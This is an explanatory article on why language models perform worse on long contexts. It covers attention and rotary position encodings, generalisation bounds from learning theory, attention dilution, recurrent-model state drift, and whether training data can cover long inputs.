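# Why language models trained on familiar inputs do worse on long contexts, and whether training data can cover them

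## What is the problem with long contexts, and why does training work so well on familiar inputs?

A large language model is a program that continues text one token at a time. A token is a common word, a fragment of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and in English it averages about three quarters of a word. The context is all the text available to the model when it produces the next token, including the user's question, any documents that came with it, the conversation so far and whatever the model has already written. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

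Context windows have grown quickly. ChatGPT launched in late 2022 with a window of 8,192 tokens, about fifteen pages, according to Understanding AI's 2024 explainer *Why large language models struggle with long contexts*. By 2024, GPT-4o accepted 128,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted two million. In August 2025, Anthropic began public testing of a million-token window for Claude Sonnet 4 (Willison, 2025). A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

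A model can accept a long text and still work poorly with it. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) tests this by keeping the one piece of evidence that answers a question fixed while adding more text around it. In the programming version, the evidence is a bug whose location and wording stay the same as related code is added. Qwen3 models (an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba) with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters lost accuracy sharply as the surrounding text grew, even though the information they needed was always there. Letting them reason in writing before answering helped in short contexts, but the benefit shrank with length until the results nearly matched those without reasoning. These models are small by 2026 standards, and the added code contains plausible false leads, so the experiment increases the number of distractions along with the length.

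Benchmarks with other designs show similar problems. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) surveys earlier work that found persistent failures in retrieving facts, aggregating them and reasoning over long inputs. That work also found that models underuse information in the middle of a long prompt.

One explanation for why language models do worse on long contexts is that their training data doesn't cover them well. Models behave reliably on inputs that resemble their training inputs, but long contexts are rare in the training data, expensive to add, and perhaps too varied for any dataset to cover. This explanation relies on an idea from learning theory, which is easier to judge after seeing how a model uses its context and how developers train it.

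### How a model uses its context, and how it learns to

Nearly all current models use an operation called attention, in which each token takes a weighted average over the tokens before it. For the token at position $i$ the model computes a list of numbers called a query, and for each token $j$ up to that point two more lists, a key and a value. The query and key together yield a matching score $s_{ij}$, and the scores become weights:

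$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The model uses them to average the values, then uses the result to update its internal representation of token $i$. It repeats this in many layers, each with many separate sets of queries and keys. Understanding AI explains that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, because the model compares each token with every earlier one. Ten times the text therefore takes about a hundred times as many comparisons.

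A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, which would make "dog bites man" hard to tell from "man bites dog". Models therefore need a position encoding, an extra signal that marks where each token is. The most common one, rotary position embedding (RoPE), rotates each query and key through angles proportional to its position, so that the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. A model trained only on distances up to 8,000 tokens has not been trained on the angles for a distance of 30,000. Developers can reduce this mismatch by slowing the rotation. For example, Helm, Daheim and Gurevych (2025), in *Token Weighting for Long-Range Language Modeling*, started with Meta's Llama-3 8B, which has a training length of 8,192 tokens. They raised the constant that sets the rotation speeds from 500,000 to 15.3 million, then trained the model further on sequences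 of 32,768 tokens.

That last step belongs to one of several stages in the making of a model. In pretraining, by far the largest, the model works through trillions of tokens of text and learns to predict each next token from the ones before. For a text of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the quantity that training pushes down, the loss, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

so the model pays for every token to which it gave a low probability, and every token counts equally. Most of this happens on fairly short sequences. Next comes context extension, further training that makes the model usable at greater lengths. Gao, Zhang and Callan (2024), in *ACER*, place it after general pretraining and before the stages that teach the model particular tasks, and point out that it takes up only a limited portion of the whole. Afterwards developers fine-tune the model on sample requests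 with good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

Training on short inputs first and then on long ones produces long-context ability more efficiently than training at full length throughout, according to the work that *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* reviews. The review also notes that adapting a model to long inputs can make it worse on short ones.

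### The guarantee for familiar inputs

There is a good mathematical reason to trust a trained model on inputs that come from the same source as its training examples. The simplest version concerns a finite set $H$ of candidate functions, each of which assigns an answer to every possible input. Suppose that one of them, $f$, is always right. A learner receives $N$ examples, each consisting of an input drawn independently from a source $D$ and the answer that $f$ gives, and then picks any function in $H$ that agrees with all the examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, prove that if

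$$N \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen function errs on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the inputs from $D$.

In the proof, a function is bad if it errs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of $D$. A bad function agrees with one randomly drawn example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $N$ of them with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon N}$. There are at most $|H|$ bad functions, so the probability that at least one of them agrees with all $N$ examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon N}$. Setting this bound equal to $\delta$ and solving for $N$ gives the formula.

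Suppose each function in a set needs 1,000 bits to write down, so that $|H| = 2^{1000}$, and we want an error below 1% with 99% confidence. Then $\ln|H|$ is about 693.1, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6, and dividing their sum by 0.01 gives 69,775. About 70,000 examples are therefore enough to find a nearly correct function among roughly $10^{301}$ candidates. Because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of candidates, doubling that number adds only about 69 examples. The formula does not include the number of possible inputs, so the result holds even if the learner sees almost none of them in training.

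Real language models fit this picture loosely. An 8-billion-parameter model with 16 bits per parameter is one of $2^{128{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ functions. For that many functions, the formula requires about nine trillion independent examples, but neighbouring tokens in a document are far from independent. The formula also assumes that some function always predicts the next word correctly, and no such function exists. The textbook drops this assumption in its next chapter, but then guarantees only an error close to the best that $H$ allows. The formula is therefore not a reliable estimate of how much data a language model needs, but its main condition, that training and test inputs come from one source, does carry over.

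The proof fails without that condition. Suppose that training inputs come from $Q$ and test inputs from a different source $P$. A bad function is now one that errs on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of $P$, but its chance of surviving a training example depends on how often it errs on $Q$, and the two error rates can be unrelated. For example, a function might answer exactly as $f$ does on inputs of up to 8,000 tokens and answer "no" to everything longer. If no training input exceeds 8,000 tokens, this function survives every training example, however many there are. Its chance of surviving all $N$ examples is therefore 1, and the proof can no longer bound it by $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows.

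A less obvious weakness is that the guarantee covers only the average error over the source, so a function can satisfy it and still fail on every input of a rare kind. Suppose one training input in a thousand is long. A function that gets every long input wrong and every short one right has an overall error of 0.1%, well within the 1% allowed in the example above. To guarantee an error below 1% on long inputs, the learner must bring the overall error below 0.001%, which, by the formula, takes 70 million examples. About 70,000 of these will be long, which is as many as the learner would need if it trained on long inputs alone, so in this argument the other 69.93 million contribute nothing. In practice short examples must help a good deal, or a brief stage of context extension could never work, but that help comes from the way models happen to generalise and is not guaranteed by the theorem.

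Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, write that when the two sources, $Q$ and $P$, differ substantially, "there can be no hope for generalization". They then try to measure how much difference a learner can tolerate. Their simplest bound limits the gap between a function's average loss on $Q$ and on $P$ to a constant times the total difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to each input. This bound is useless for long contexts because if, for example, every training input is under 8,000 tokens and every test input is over, the total difference takes its largest possible value and the bound doesn't rule out any gap in loss.

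Their better measure, the discrepancy, takes pairs of functions in $H$ and asks how far the amount of disagreement between the two can change from one source to the other. The resulting bound on the error under $P$ adds up four terms:

- the error of the best function for $P$ that $H$ contains
- how far the learned function is from the best one for $Q$
- the discrepancy between $P$ and $Q$
- how far apart the two best functions are, measured on $Q$

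Adding more short training text from $Q$ shrinks only the second of these. However, the discrepancy can be small even when the sources share no inputs, provided that any two functions in $H$ that agree on short inputs also agree on long ones. Whether this condition holds depends on which functions a model can learn. For some tasks, theorists have found bounds that depend on the length of the training examples as well as their number.

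### Three ways for a long input to be new

A long input can fall outside the training distribution in several ways, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

The simplest kind of novelty is an input longer than anything in training. Keeping performance on such inputs is called length generalisation. Position encodings make the difficulty clear, because the model has to handle distances between tokens that no training example contained. Context extension removes this kind of novelty, but only up to the longest length used in the extra training.

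An input can also be familiar in length but unfamiliar in content. Gao and colleagues gave several models trivia-style questions from a dataset called Natural Questions, each with 100 Wikipedia passages of about 100 words. The resulting inputs of roughly 10,000 words were far shorter than the 512,000-token window of ProLong, an open model built on Llama-3 8B. ProLong got 26.0% of the answers exactly right. Meta's short-context version of Llama-3 8B got 38.8%, even though it could take in only as many passages as fit into 8,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues attribute ProLong's result to its fine-tuning data, which resembled standard question answering and did not prepare it to find answers among many search results. Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token window, scored 36.5% on the same task but did much worse than ProLong on questions about whole books.

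The comparison is imperfect because Meta fine-tuned its model on private data that may have been better, and cutting off the later passages probably does little harm if the search engine lists the likeliest ones first. But when Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a model closely related to ProLong on examples of this task, it reached 44.6%, so the context window was already large enough.

The remaining situation is harder to notice, because the input's length and subject matter may both look ordinary. The input can have a long-range dependency, meaning that the right prediction or answer needs information from far back, when training seldom rewarded the model for looking that far. Helm and colleagues take an example from *One Hundred Years of Solitude*. In the sixth chapter, the name Melquíades appears after an absence of 10,000 tokens. A model limited to 8,000 tokens of context cannot see any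 earlier mention of him and gives the first fragment of the name, "Mel", a probability of about 0.8%. A model with 32,000 tokens of context gives it about 2.3%. For the next fragment, the probability rises from 53% with the shorter context to 98% with the longer one. The two models predict most of the other words in the phrase nearly equally well, because the few words before them either determine them or leave them uncertain, regardless of what came earlier in the novel.

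Such moments are a small part of ordinary text. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to make the same accurate prediction it makes with all of it. In sequences of 1,000 to 7,000 tokens from long documents, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75 to 80% of cases. The training loss counts each token equally, so a model can reduce most of it by using only the last paragraph or so. Longer documents add more tokens that need only nearby text, along with the few that depend on distant text, so a developer can train on very long text and still teach the model little about using it.

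*No More Free Lunch* (2026) offers evidence that longer inputs hurt performance more on complex tasks than on simple ones. The experiment trained Qwen3.5-4B, whose context window already covers 256,000 tokens, on tasks over collections of documents at lengths from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, then tested it at 64,000 and 128,000. The paper sorts these tasks by what it calls corpus task complexity. At 128,000 tokens, the models kept between 28% and 100% of their 32,000-token performance on low-complexity tasks, but only 4% to 14% on high-complexity ones. Length alone cannot account for this difference, because both groups faced the same increase and 128,000 tokens fit well within the original model's window. The paper also reports that most successful demonstrations of short training carrying over to long inputs used simple tasks, which casts doubt on whether those successes would extend to complex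 ones.

### The argument in four premises

The explanation from training data can now be put in order.

1. Training makes a model reliable on inputs from its training distribution.
2. Most of the long contexts that a model meets in use lie outside that distribution, because long training examples are scarce and of few kinds.
3. The variety of possible contexts grows combinatorially with length, so sampling enough of them to bring the rest within the distribution is very costly.
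4. Synthetic data, which a program or a model writes, assembles or alters, is the cheap substitute, and it may not match what people actually do with long contexts.

If all four hold, models that learn as current ones do will remain less reliable on long contexts than on short ones, and enlarging the context window will not help by itself.

The theorem supports the first premise, though reliability on average is little evidence of reliability on rare inputs. Gao and colleagues support the second by pointing out that people do not naturally produce very long texts. Those that exist are mostly organised and compact, such as novels and code, whereas a model in use may have to deal with a month of a company's email or text left over from its own earlier attempts at a task. People also find long texts hard to read, so paying them to write questions and answers about them is expensive, and the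 answers are less reliable.

Records of AI agents at work are a possible source of long training examples, but the long ones can be both rare and poor in quality. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) examined such records for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Most fitted within 32,768 tokens, and the standard fine-tuning procedure cut off the ends of those that did not. Doubling the training window to 65,536 tokens kept more of the long records, but the ordinary setup scored somewhat better. The researchers attribute this to the longest records, which they say tend to be noisy and less informative. This seems plausible, since an agent that needs 60,000 tokens has often gone wrong somewhere, but a test made up mostly of shorter tasks would not reveal much benefit from long training even if there were one.

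The third premise is the most open to attack. Helm and colleagues write that the number of possible strings "explodes with sequence length" and that common training data contains only a small share of them. Gao and colleagues go further and call it potentially "mathematically intractable" for a stage of context extension to cover every long-context task. The number of strings does grow very quickly, since each doubling of the length squares it, but it is already too large to cover in short texts, which models handle very well. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of just 100 tokens. As the formula above shows, a learner can succeed after seeing only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. To explain why long contexts are harder, the premise therefore needs something other than the number of strings to grow with length, such as the number of different skills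 that long inputs require or the number of ways in which distant parts of a text can affect each other. Gao and colleagues make this stronger claim when they write that task patterns, as well as language, become more complex, but it is much harder to measure.

As for the fourth, their own method is a fair example of the substitute. They start from real questions and documents, break each long context into chunks, and have a short-context model rank the chunks by usefulness and write a reasoned answer from the best few. They then train a long-context model to produce that answer from the whole, unsorted context. The procedure needs no human labeling. It produced the 44.6% on Natural Questions, compared with 40.8% for the short-context model using the same ranking trick at test time. It is encouraging that the long-context model did better than the pipeline that generated its training answers.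 However, many questions and documents already existed for this task, and a handful of short passages usually contain the answer.

### Is it only an engineering problem?

Some of the people who build these models think the difficulty is mundane. In February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel said that context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since, and that users report a decline in quality when contexts get much longer than that. He asked why we should then expect contexts of 10 or 100 million tokens, enough for a model to build up the equivalent of six months on the job.

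Amodei answered that this was "an engineering and inference problem", not a research problem. Inference here means running the finished model for users, which requires keeping data about every token of the context in the processors' memory. Amodei said that if a developer trains a model at a short context length and serves it at a long one, "maybe you get these degradations" in quality, and added that training at long lengths is perhaps harder.

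Amodei is describing the simplest kind of novelty, inputs longer than those in training, and the remedy for that is to train on longer ones. The remark leaves open whether those longer inputs would have the right contents, or would reward the model for connecting things that are far apart. Amodei also qualified the remark with "maybe," so it is weak evidence about why any particular model does worse on long contexts.

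Patel then asked whether training on longer contexts would mean fewer samples for the same amount of compute, but moved on before Amodei could reply. The arithmetic supports this concern. Ten billion tokens make up about 1.2 million sequences of 8,192 tokens, but only 10,000 sequences of a million. Attention also takes more compute over longer sequences, which would reduce the number further. Sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs for a given accuracy, counts independent examples, and 10,000 is well short of the 70,000 in the small worked case above. The loss is less drastic than the number of sequences suggests, because a million-token sequence contains a million predictions to learn from. But those predictions all come from the same document or session, and if Vakilian and colleagues' measurements hold at such lengths, most of them depend on the last hundred tokens.

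Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei in effect replied to the third premise. As Amodei recalled, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of fiction of about a billion words, and getting better at that text did not carry over well to other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad scrape of web pages and began to generalise. Given a new list of house sizes and prices, it would continue the pattern with a crude linear regression. On this account, developers gather varied data so that a model will generalise, without trying to cover every document or skill. This precedent does count against any version of the argument that requires training to sample all long contexts. But it depended on the web already holding a vast range of short texts that people had written for their own reasons, and there is no comparable supply of million-token contexts to scrape.

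## What goes wrong inside a model when the input is longer than its training inputs?

Amodei suggested that quality may fall when developers train a model on short contexts and then serve it on long ones. Researchers have found several ways this can happen, some in the position encoding, some in attention itself and some in models without attention. A shortage of long examples can't explain any of these failures that remain after developers train at the longer length.

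### Unseen positions

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) rotates the numbers in each query and key in pairs, and each pair turns at its own speed. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 128 numbers in each query and key, which makes 64 pairs. Counting from 0, pair $n$ turns by

$$\theta_n = 10{,}000^{-2n/128}$$

radians per token. Researchers call the constant 10,000 the base. The matching score for a query and a key that are $m$ tokens apart is a sum of waves:

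$$s(m) = \sum_{n=0}^{63} r_n \cos(m\theta_n + \varphi_n)$$

The content of the two tokens sets the sizes $r_n$ and the starting angles $\varphi_n$.

The fastest pair completes a turn every 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. Meta trained Llama 2 on sequences of 4,096 tokens. Over that distance, the fastest pair completes about 650 turns, but the slowest turns only 27 degrees. By 32,768 tokens, the slowest has turned 217 degrees. If it starts at an angle of zero, where it adds most to the score, its contribution falls to 89% of the starting value at 4,096 tokens and to −80% at 32,768. A pair that always raised the match's score in training therefore lowers it at the longer distance. The fast pairs don't have this problem, because they have already passed through every angle many times at short distances.

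In *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023) calculated that 46 of Llama 2's 64 pairs complete at least one turn within 4,096 tokens and the other 18 do not. To test whether those 18 caused the problem, they changed the base and fine-tuned the model, still on 4,096-token sequences. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

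A lower base makes the slow pairs turn faster. Perplexity on longer texts improved as the base fell, and the improvement sped up at 2,608, 1,304 and 652, where the slowest pair covers roughly a quarter, a half and the whole of a turn within the training length. With a base of 500, the model still performed well on texts of more than 48,000 tokens. Because the fine-tuning included no text longer than the training length, this is good evidence that the missing angles caused the poor performance on long texts. Raising the base also helped, because slower rotation keeps long distances within the angles covered in training, but only up to a limit, beyond which perplexity rose steeply.

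Most repairs slow the rotation. Position interpolation, one of the earliest, divides every position by $s$, the ratio of the new length to the old. With $s = 8$, Llama 2's slowest pair again turns only 27 degrees by token 32,768. However, the fast pairs slow down as well, and the model needs those to tell neighbouring tokens apart. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, report that models extended in this way began to degrade at a factor of about eight, even after fine-tuning. Their own method, YaRN, treats each pair according to how many turns it completes within the training length:

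- a pair that completes less than one turn rotates $s$ times more slowly
- a pair that completes more than 32 turns keeps its speed
- a pair in between gets a blend of the two speeds

In Llama 2, these rules slow 18 pairs fully, slow 25 partly and leave the other 21 unchanged. YaRN also multiplies the matching scores by $(0.1 \ln s + 1)^2$, which is about 1.46 when $s = 8$. This concentrates attention on the highest-scoring tokens.

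Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 64,000-token stretches of books, with $s = 16$. On long mathematical documents, perplexity fell from 3.51 with 8,192 tokens of context to 2.42 with 65,536, then jumped above 10 at 131,072. They doubled $s$ to 32 and trained for another 200 steps on the same 64,000-token stretches. Perplexity at 131,072 tokens dropped to 2.37, although no training text was that long.

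Low perplexity doesn't guarantee that a model is using distant text. Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, applied YaRN without training on long inputs and compared it with cutting the input down to the training length. The two methods behaved almost identically. Perplexity stayed steady on inputs up to twice the training length, but neither method could retrieve information from far back in the input. Perplexity can hide this failure because, as Vakilian and colleagues measured, most next tokens depend on nearby text.

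Gelberg and colleagues explain the failure through attention heads, the separate sets of queries and keys within each layer. Heads that match tokens by content rely mainly on the slow pairs. With $s = 8$, an angle that used to correspond to a distance of 2,000 tokens now corresponds to 16,000, which shifts those heads' attention weights. Any rescaling that keeps the slow pairs within familiar angles has this side effect, so the model needs further training to adjust.

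Their alternative is to remove the position encoding after pretraining and then train briefly at the original length. The model can still work out the order of tokens, because each token attends only to those before it. They tested half-billion-parameter models on finding one planted item among several in inputs twice the training length. The method succeeded 41.6% of the time, against 0.5% for YaRN without training on long inputs and zero for the unmodified model. A model that never had a position encoding scored 36.2%, but it learned less well in pretraining. On Llama 2 7B the method's advantage was smaller. It averaged 26.1 on three long-document tasks, against 21.9 for the better of two rescaling methods.

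Recent models combine rescaling with training on long inputs, and they limit how much of the model depends on long-distance rotation. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes extending a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. Some of its layers attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so longer inputs don't expose them to new distances. The developers applied YaRN only to the layers that attend to the whole input, which worked better than raising the base in all layers. A version with unchanged rotation speeds collapsed past 32,000 tokens, even though it also went through the extension stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which covers a model with a million-token window, describes rotating only the last 64 numbers in each query and key, so the rest can match content regardless of distance.

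### Diluted attention

Attention weights sum to one, so each token added to the context takes some weight from the others. Suppose that one relevant token scores $\Delta$ higher than each of the other $n-1$ tokens, which all score the same. Its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + n - 1}$$

If the relevant token's advantage is $\Delta = 10$, then $e^{\Delta}$ is about 22,026, and the token gets 95.7% of the weight among 1,000 tokens but only 2.2% among 1,000,000. In the longer input, the average the model computes consists almost entirely of irrelevant material. To keep 95.7% of the weight at that length, the token would need an advantage of about 16.9. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that the advantage needed to hold a given share of the weight grows with the logarithm of the length.

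*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković et al., 2024) proves that a trained model can't widen the gap between attention scores indefinitely. Its parameters are fixed and its vocabulary is finite, so the gap between the highest and lowest scores in any head has a maximum, $\delta$. In an input of $n$ tokens, no token's attention weight can then exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, which goes to zero as the input grows.

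How soon dilution matters depends on the gap $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured it in two of Google's Gemma models on about 4,000 tokens of code. The average across heads was just under 6 in both, and the largest value was 32.7. For a head with a gap of 5.8, the bound limits any token to 0.03% of the weight at a million tokens. For the head with a gap of 32.7, the bound has no effect until the input exceeds a hundred trillion tokens. The theorem therefore guarantees dilution eventually, but it doesn't show that dilution affects the sharpest heads at any length now in use.

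Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution directly. They trained a model built on Qwen3-0.6B to read a collection of documents and a query, then output the code number of the document that answers the query. They trained it on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 500 to 10,000 (about a million tokens). The model restarts its position numbering at each document and always places the query at position 300. Larger collections therefore produce no unfamiliar rotation angles, so unseen positions cannot be the cause of any failure.

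On search questions from the MS MARCO dataset, the share of correct first answers fell from 95.8% with 500 documents to 0.2% with 10,000. At layer 19, where the model determines the first digit of its answer, the size of the right document's contribution relative to the layer's whole output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The whole output shrank by only about 36%, so material from other documents had replaced the right document's contribution.

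Dilution does not explain all of the drop in accuracy. A conventional search model, which encodes each document separately and so has no attention across documents to dilute, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same test. Larger collections contain more documents that almost match the query, which makes the task harder for any method. Gemini-3-flash, a commercial long-context model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. Gollapudi and colleagues see this as the same collapse, but the drop is only slightly larger than the conventional search model's, so it is weak evidence of dilution in Gemini.

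Dilution better explains the rest of their own model's fall in accuracy, from around 20% to almost nothing, because fixes aimed at dilution recover about that much. Multiplying the matching scores by a constant times the logarithm of the number of documents raised accuracy at 10,000 documents to about 17%. Keeping only the 256 highest-scoring documents, from a middle layer onwards, raised it to 18.8%, and using both fixes raised it to about 20%.

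However, assuming a fixed advantage overestimates the model. With 2,500 documents, at least one head in layer 19 ranked the right document first for 51% of queries. With 10,000 documents, this fell to 8%, so the matching had deteriorated along with the attention weights.

Another fix is to replace the exponential formula with one that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* shows that $k$ relevant tokens can then keep a weight of $1/k$ each at any length, if their scores exceed all the others by a fixed margin.

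DeepSeek-V4 instead reduces the number of entries that compete for attention. It merges groups of neighbouring tokens into single entries, and in some layers each token attends only to a fixed number of the best-matching entries and a window of recent tokens. Other layers merge much larger groups and attend to every entry, so the number of competing entries still grows with length but stays far below the number of tokens. DeepSeek adopted this design mainly to save computation, but it also limits dilution.

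### Unexplored states in recurrent models

Recurrent models have neither of these problems, because they do not compare each token with all the earlier ones. They read tokens one at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, called the state. In Mamba and Mamba-2, two well-known examples, the update has the form

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the current input, $h_t$ is the new state, and $A_t$ and $B_t$ control what the model keeps and what it adds. Earlier text can affect the next prediction only through $h_t$. The same update could run forever, yet these models often fail soon after their training length.

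Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, tested for this with position-wise perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(t) = \exp\left(\mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(x_t \mid x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})\right]\right)$$

Position-wise perplexity averages the loss at position $t$ over many texts. Ordinary perplexity also averages over positions, so good early predictions can hide much worse ones later. More context should make prediction easier, so position-wise perplexity should fall or stay level as $t$ increases. Under one definition, a model generalises to a greater length if, at every position from the end of the training length up to that length, its perplexity is no higher than the lowest value it reached within the training length. Several published Mamba-2 models, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, failed this test.

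Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's unexplored states hypothesis is that a long input drives the model's state into values that never occurred in training. Training normally starts each sequence from a state of all zeros, so a model trained on 2,048-token sequences is only trained on states it can reach from zero in 2,048 steps. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba-2, the spread of values in the state nearly doubled between positions 2,048 and 8,192. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also compared predictions with and without the earliest part of the context. In the failing models, removing very distant tokens changed the predictions a great deal, though it should hardly matter in ordinary text.

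More training on short text made the problem worse. An 85-million-parameter Mamba-2 trained on 1,024-token sequences began to fail on longer ones only after its training text exceeded 7.5 times the amount usually recommended for a model of its size. This is consistent with the model overfitting to the states that occur early in a sequence.

To test the hypothesis, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained published Mamba-2 models for another 100 steps, about 0.02% of their original training, with different starting states:

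- Random noise helped the 370-million-parameter model slightly but not the two larger ones.
- Noise with the same average and spread as real final states helped the 370- and 780-million-parameter models, but not the one with 1.3 billion.
- The final state from an unrelated text made all three generalise to 32,000 tokens.
- The final state from the previous chunk of the same text did equally well.

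With 500 steps, the benefit extended to 128,000 tokens. Results improved as the starting states came closer to those that arise in real use, as the hypothesis predicts.

Unrelated texts worked as well as continuous ones, so the models needed no long documents. To prevent this kind of failure, training has to cover the range of internal states, which is a much smaller task than covering the range of long inputs.

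A model with stable perplexity can still fail to recall what it needs from earlier in the input. After fine-tuning on 2,048-token examples with fitted noise, the 780-million-parameter model reached perfect accuracy at 256,000 tokens on an easy test, finding a five-digit number in filler text. Copying was harder. A small Mamba-2 trained to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens got 27% of characters right on sequences of 300, and starting from the final states of other sequences raised this only to 47%. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) found that a recurrent model called GDN could handle 16,384 tokens, far beyond its training length, but recalled earlier material better after further training at that length.

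### Drifting outputs

Researchers can also look for problems in a model's predictions without asking which part of the model caused them. In *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) began with two toy tasks, predicting the average of the digits in a string of zeros and ones and predicting the string's length. They trained small models on strings of up to 10 digits and tested them on strings of up to 50. Models without a position encoding learned to predict the average and could still do so on longer strings, but no model learned to predict length in a way that carried over.

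The average of the digits always lies between 0 and 1, but the length of a 50-digit string is an answer that never appeared in training. When the researchers instead asked for one divided by the square root of the length, which brings the answers for different lengths closer together, predictions were nearly perfect up to length 35.

For ordinary language, they measure how much a model's prediction changes when it sees slightly more or less of the same text. They take a passage and choose two lengths at random between half the training length and the full training length. The model then predicts the next token twice, once from the last $l_1$ tokens and once from the last $l_2$. If the two predictions give token $v$ the probabilities $p_v$ and $p'_v$, the long-short misalignment is the average over many passages and lengths of

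$$-\sum_v \left(p'_v \log p_v + p_v \log p'_v\right)$$

A lower value means closer agreement, but the value also depends on how certain the predictions are, because two identical predictions score zero only if they are completely certain. A model that is generally less sure of its predictions will therefore score higher even if length doesn't affect them.

Du and colleagues calculated misalignment for seven models and compared it with two measures of long-context performance: the logarithm of perplexity on 16,000-token texts, and the score on LongBench-E, a set of tasks with average lengths of 5,000 to 32,000 tokens.

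| Measure | Correlation with log perplexity at 16,000 tokens | Correlation with LongBench-E score |
|---|---|---|
| Long-short misalignment | 0.85 | −0.85 |
| Training loss | 0.62 | −0.55 |

Training loss can be misleading, as it was for Llama 2 7B. A version extended with YaRN had a slightly worse loss than the original (2.0 against 1.9), but lower misalignment (2.6 against 3.4) and a higher LongBench-E score (21.2 against 8.9). But two of the seven models had the same misalignment, 2.8, and very different scores, 9.2 and 24.2. With so few models, the difference between the correlations could easily be due to chance, and Du and colleagues don't claim that the correlations show causation.

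Their training experiment is more informative. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 4,096-token sequences and added a tenth of the misalignment to the loss. After 200 steps, the model scored 26.6 on LongBench-E, compared with 24.7 without this term. Adding the whole misalignment lowered the score to 19.9, perhaps because it interfered with next-token prediction. Reducing the drift directly seems to help a little, but drift may be mostly a symptom of other problems, since changing the position encoding also reduces it.

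### Which problems does longer training remove?

Developers can fix the problem of unfamiliar rotation angles, at least up to a given length, by slowing the rotation and training at that length. Training on longer sequences also exposes recurrent models to states they had missed, although training on short sequences with better starting states can do the same.

The evidence is less clear for drifting outputs. When Du and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,192-token sequences, adding misalignment to the loss still raised the LongBench-E score from 23.4 to 25.8. But many of the test inputs were longer than 8,192 tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether any drift remains within the new training length.

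Training on an angle also does not ensure that the model learns to use it. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026) found that the distances between related tokens in the training data affect which rotation speeds a model relies on. Long documents with few long-range dependencies would therefore do little to train the model to use the large angles.

Training on long inputs can delay dilution considerably by teaching a model to give relevant tokens a larger advantage. In the example above, going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens required increasing that advantage by only 6.9, which seems achievable for the sharpest heads that Veličković and colleagues measured. But training cannot eliminate dilution as long as the model's attention spreads some weight over every token.

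Rotary encoding may have a limit even when every angle is familiar. Wu, Du and Peng (2026), in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?*, consider a query that should score one token above another wherever the two appear. The fast pairs make the score rise and fall with distance, which can reverse the order of the two tokens. The slow pairs keep the order stable but barely change when a token moves by one place, so a head that relies on them can't distinguish neighbouring positions. As the context grows, more of the pairs turn often enough to count as fast. Wu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, beyond some length either a given comparison reverses too often or the head can't distinguish neighbouring positions.

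The proof covers only one comparison in one head, and a model has many heads that could divide the work. Still, the trade-off has practical effects. Across 49 task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mainly from reversed preferences and retrieval tasks from poor sensitivity to position. Adjusting the strength of the fast pairs, without training, raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 25 on Llama-3.1-8B. These gains suggest that ordinary training had left the models with badly balanced rotations, which may be one reason models trained on long inputs still lose accuracy as the input grows.

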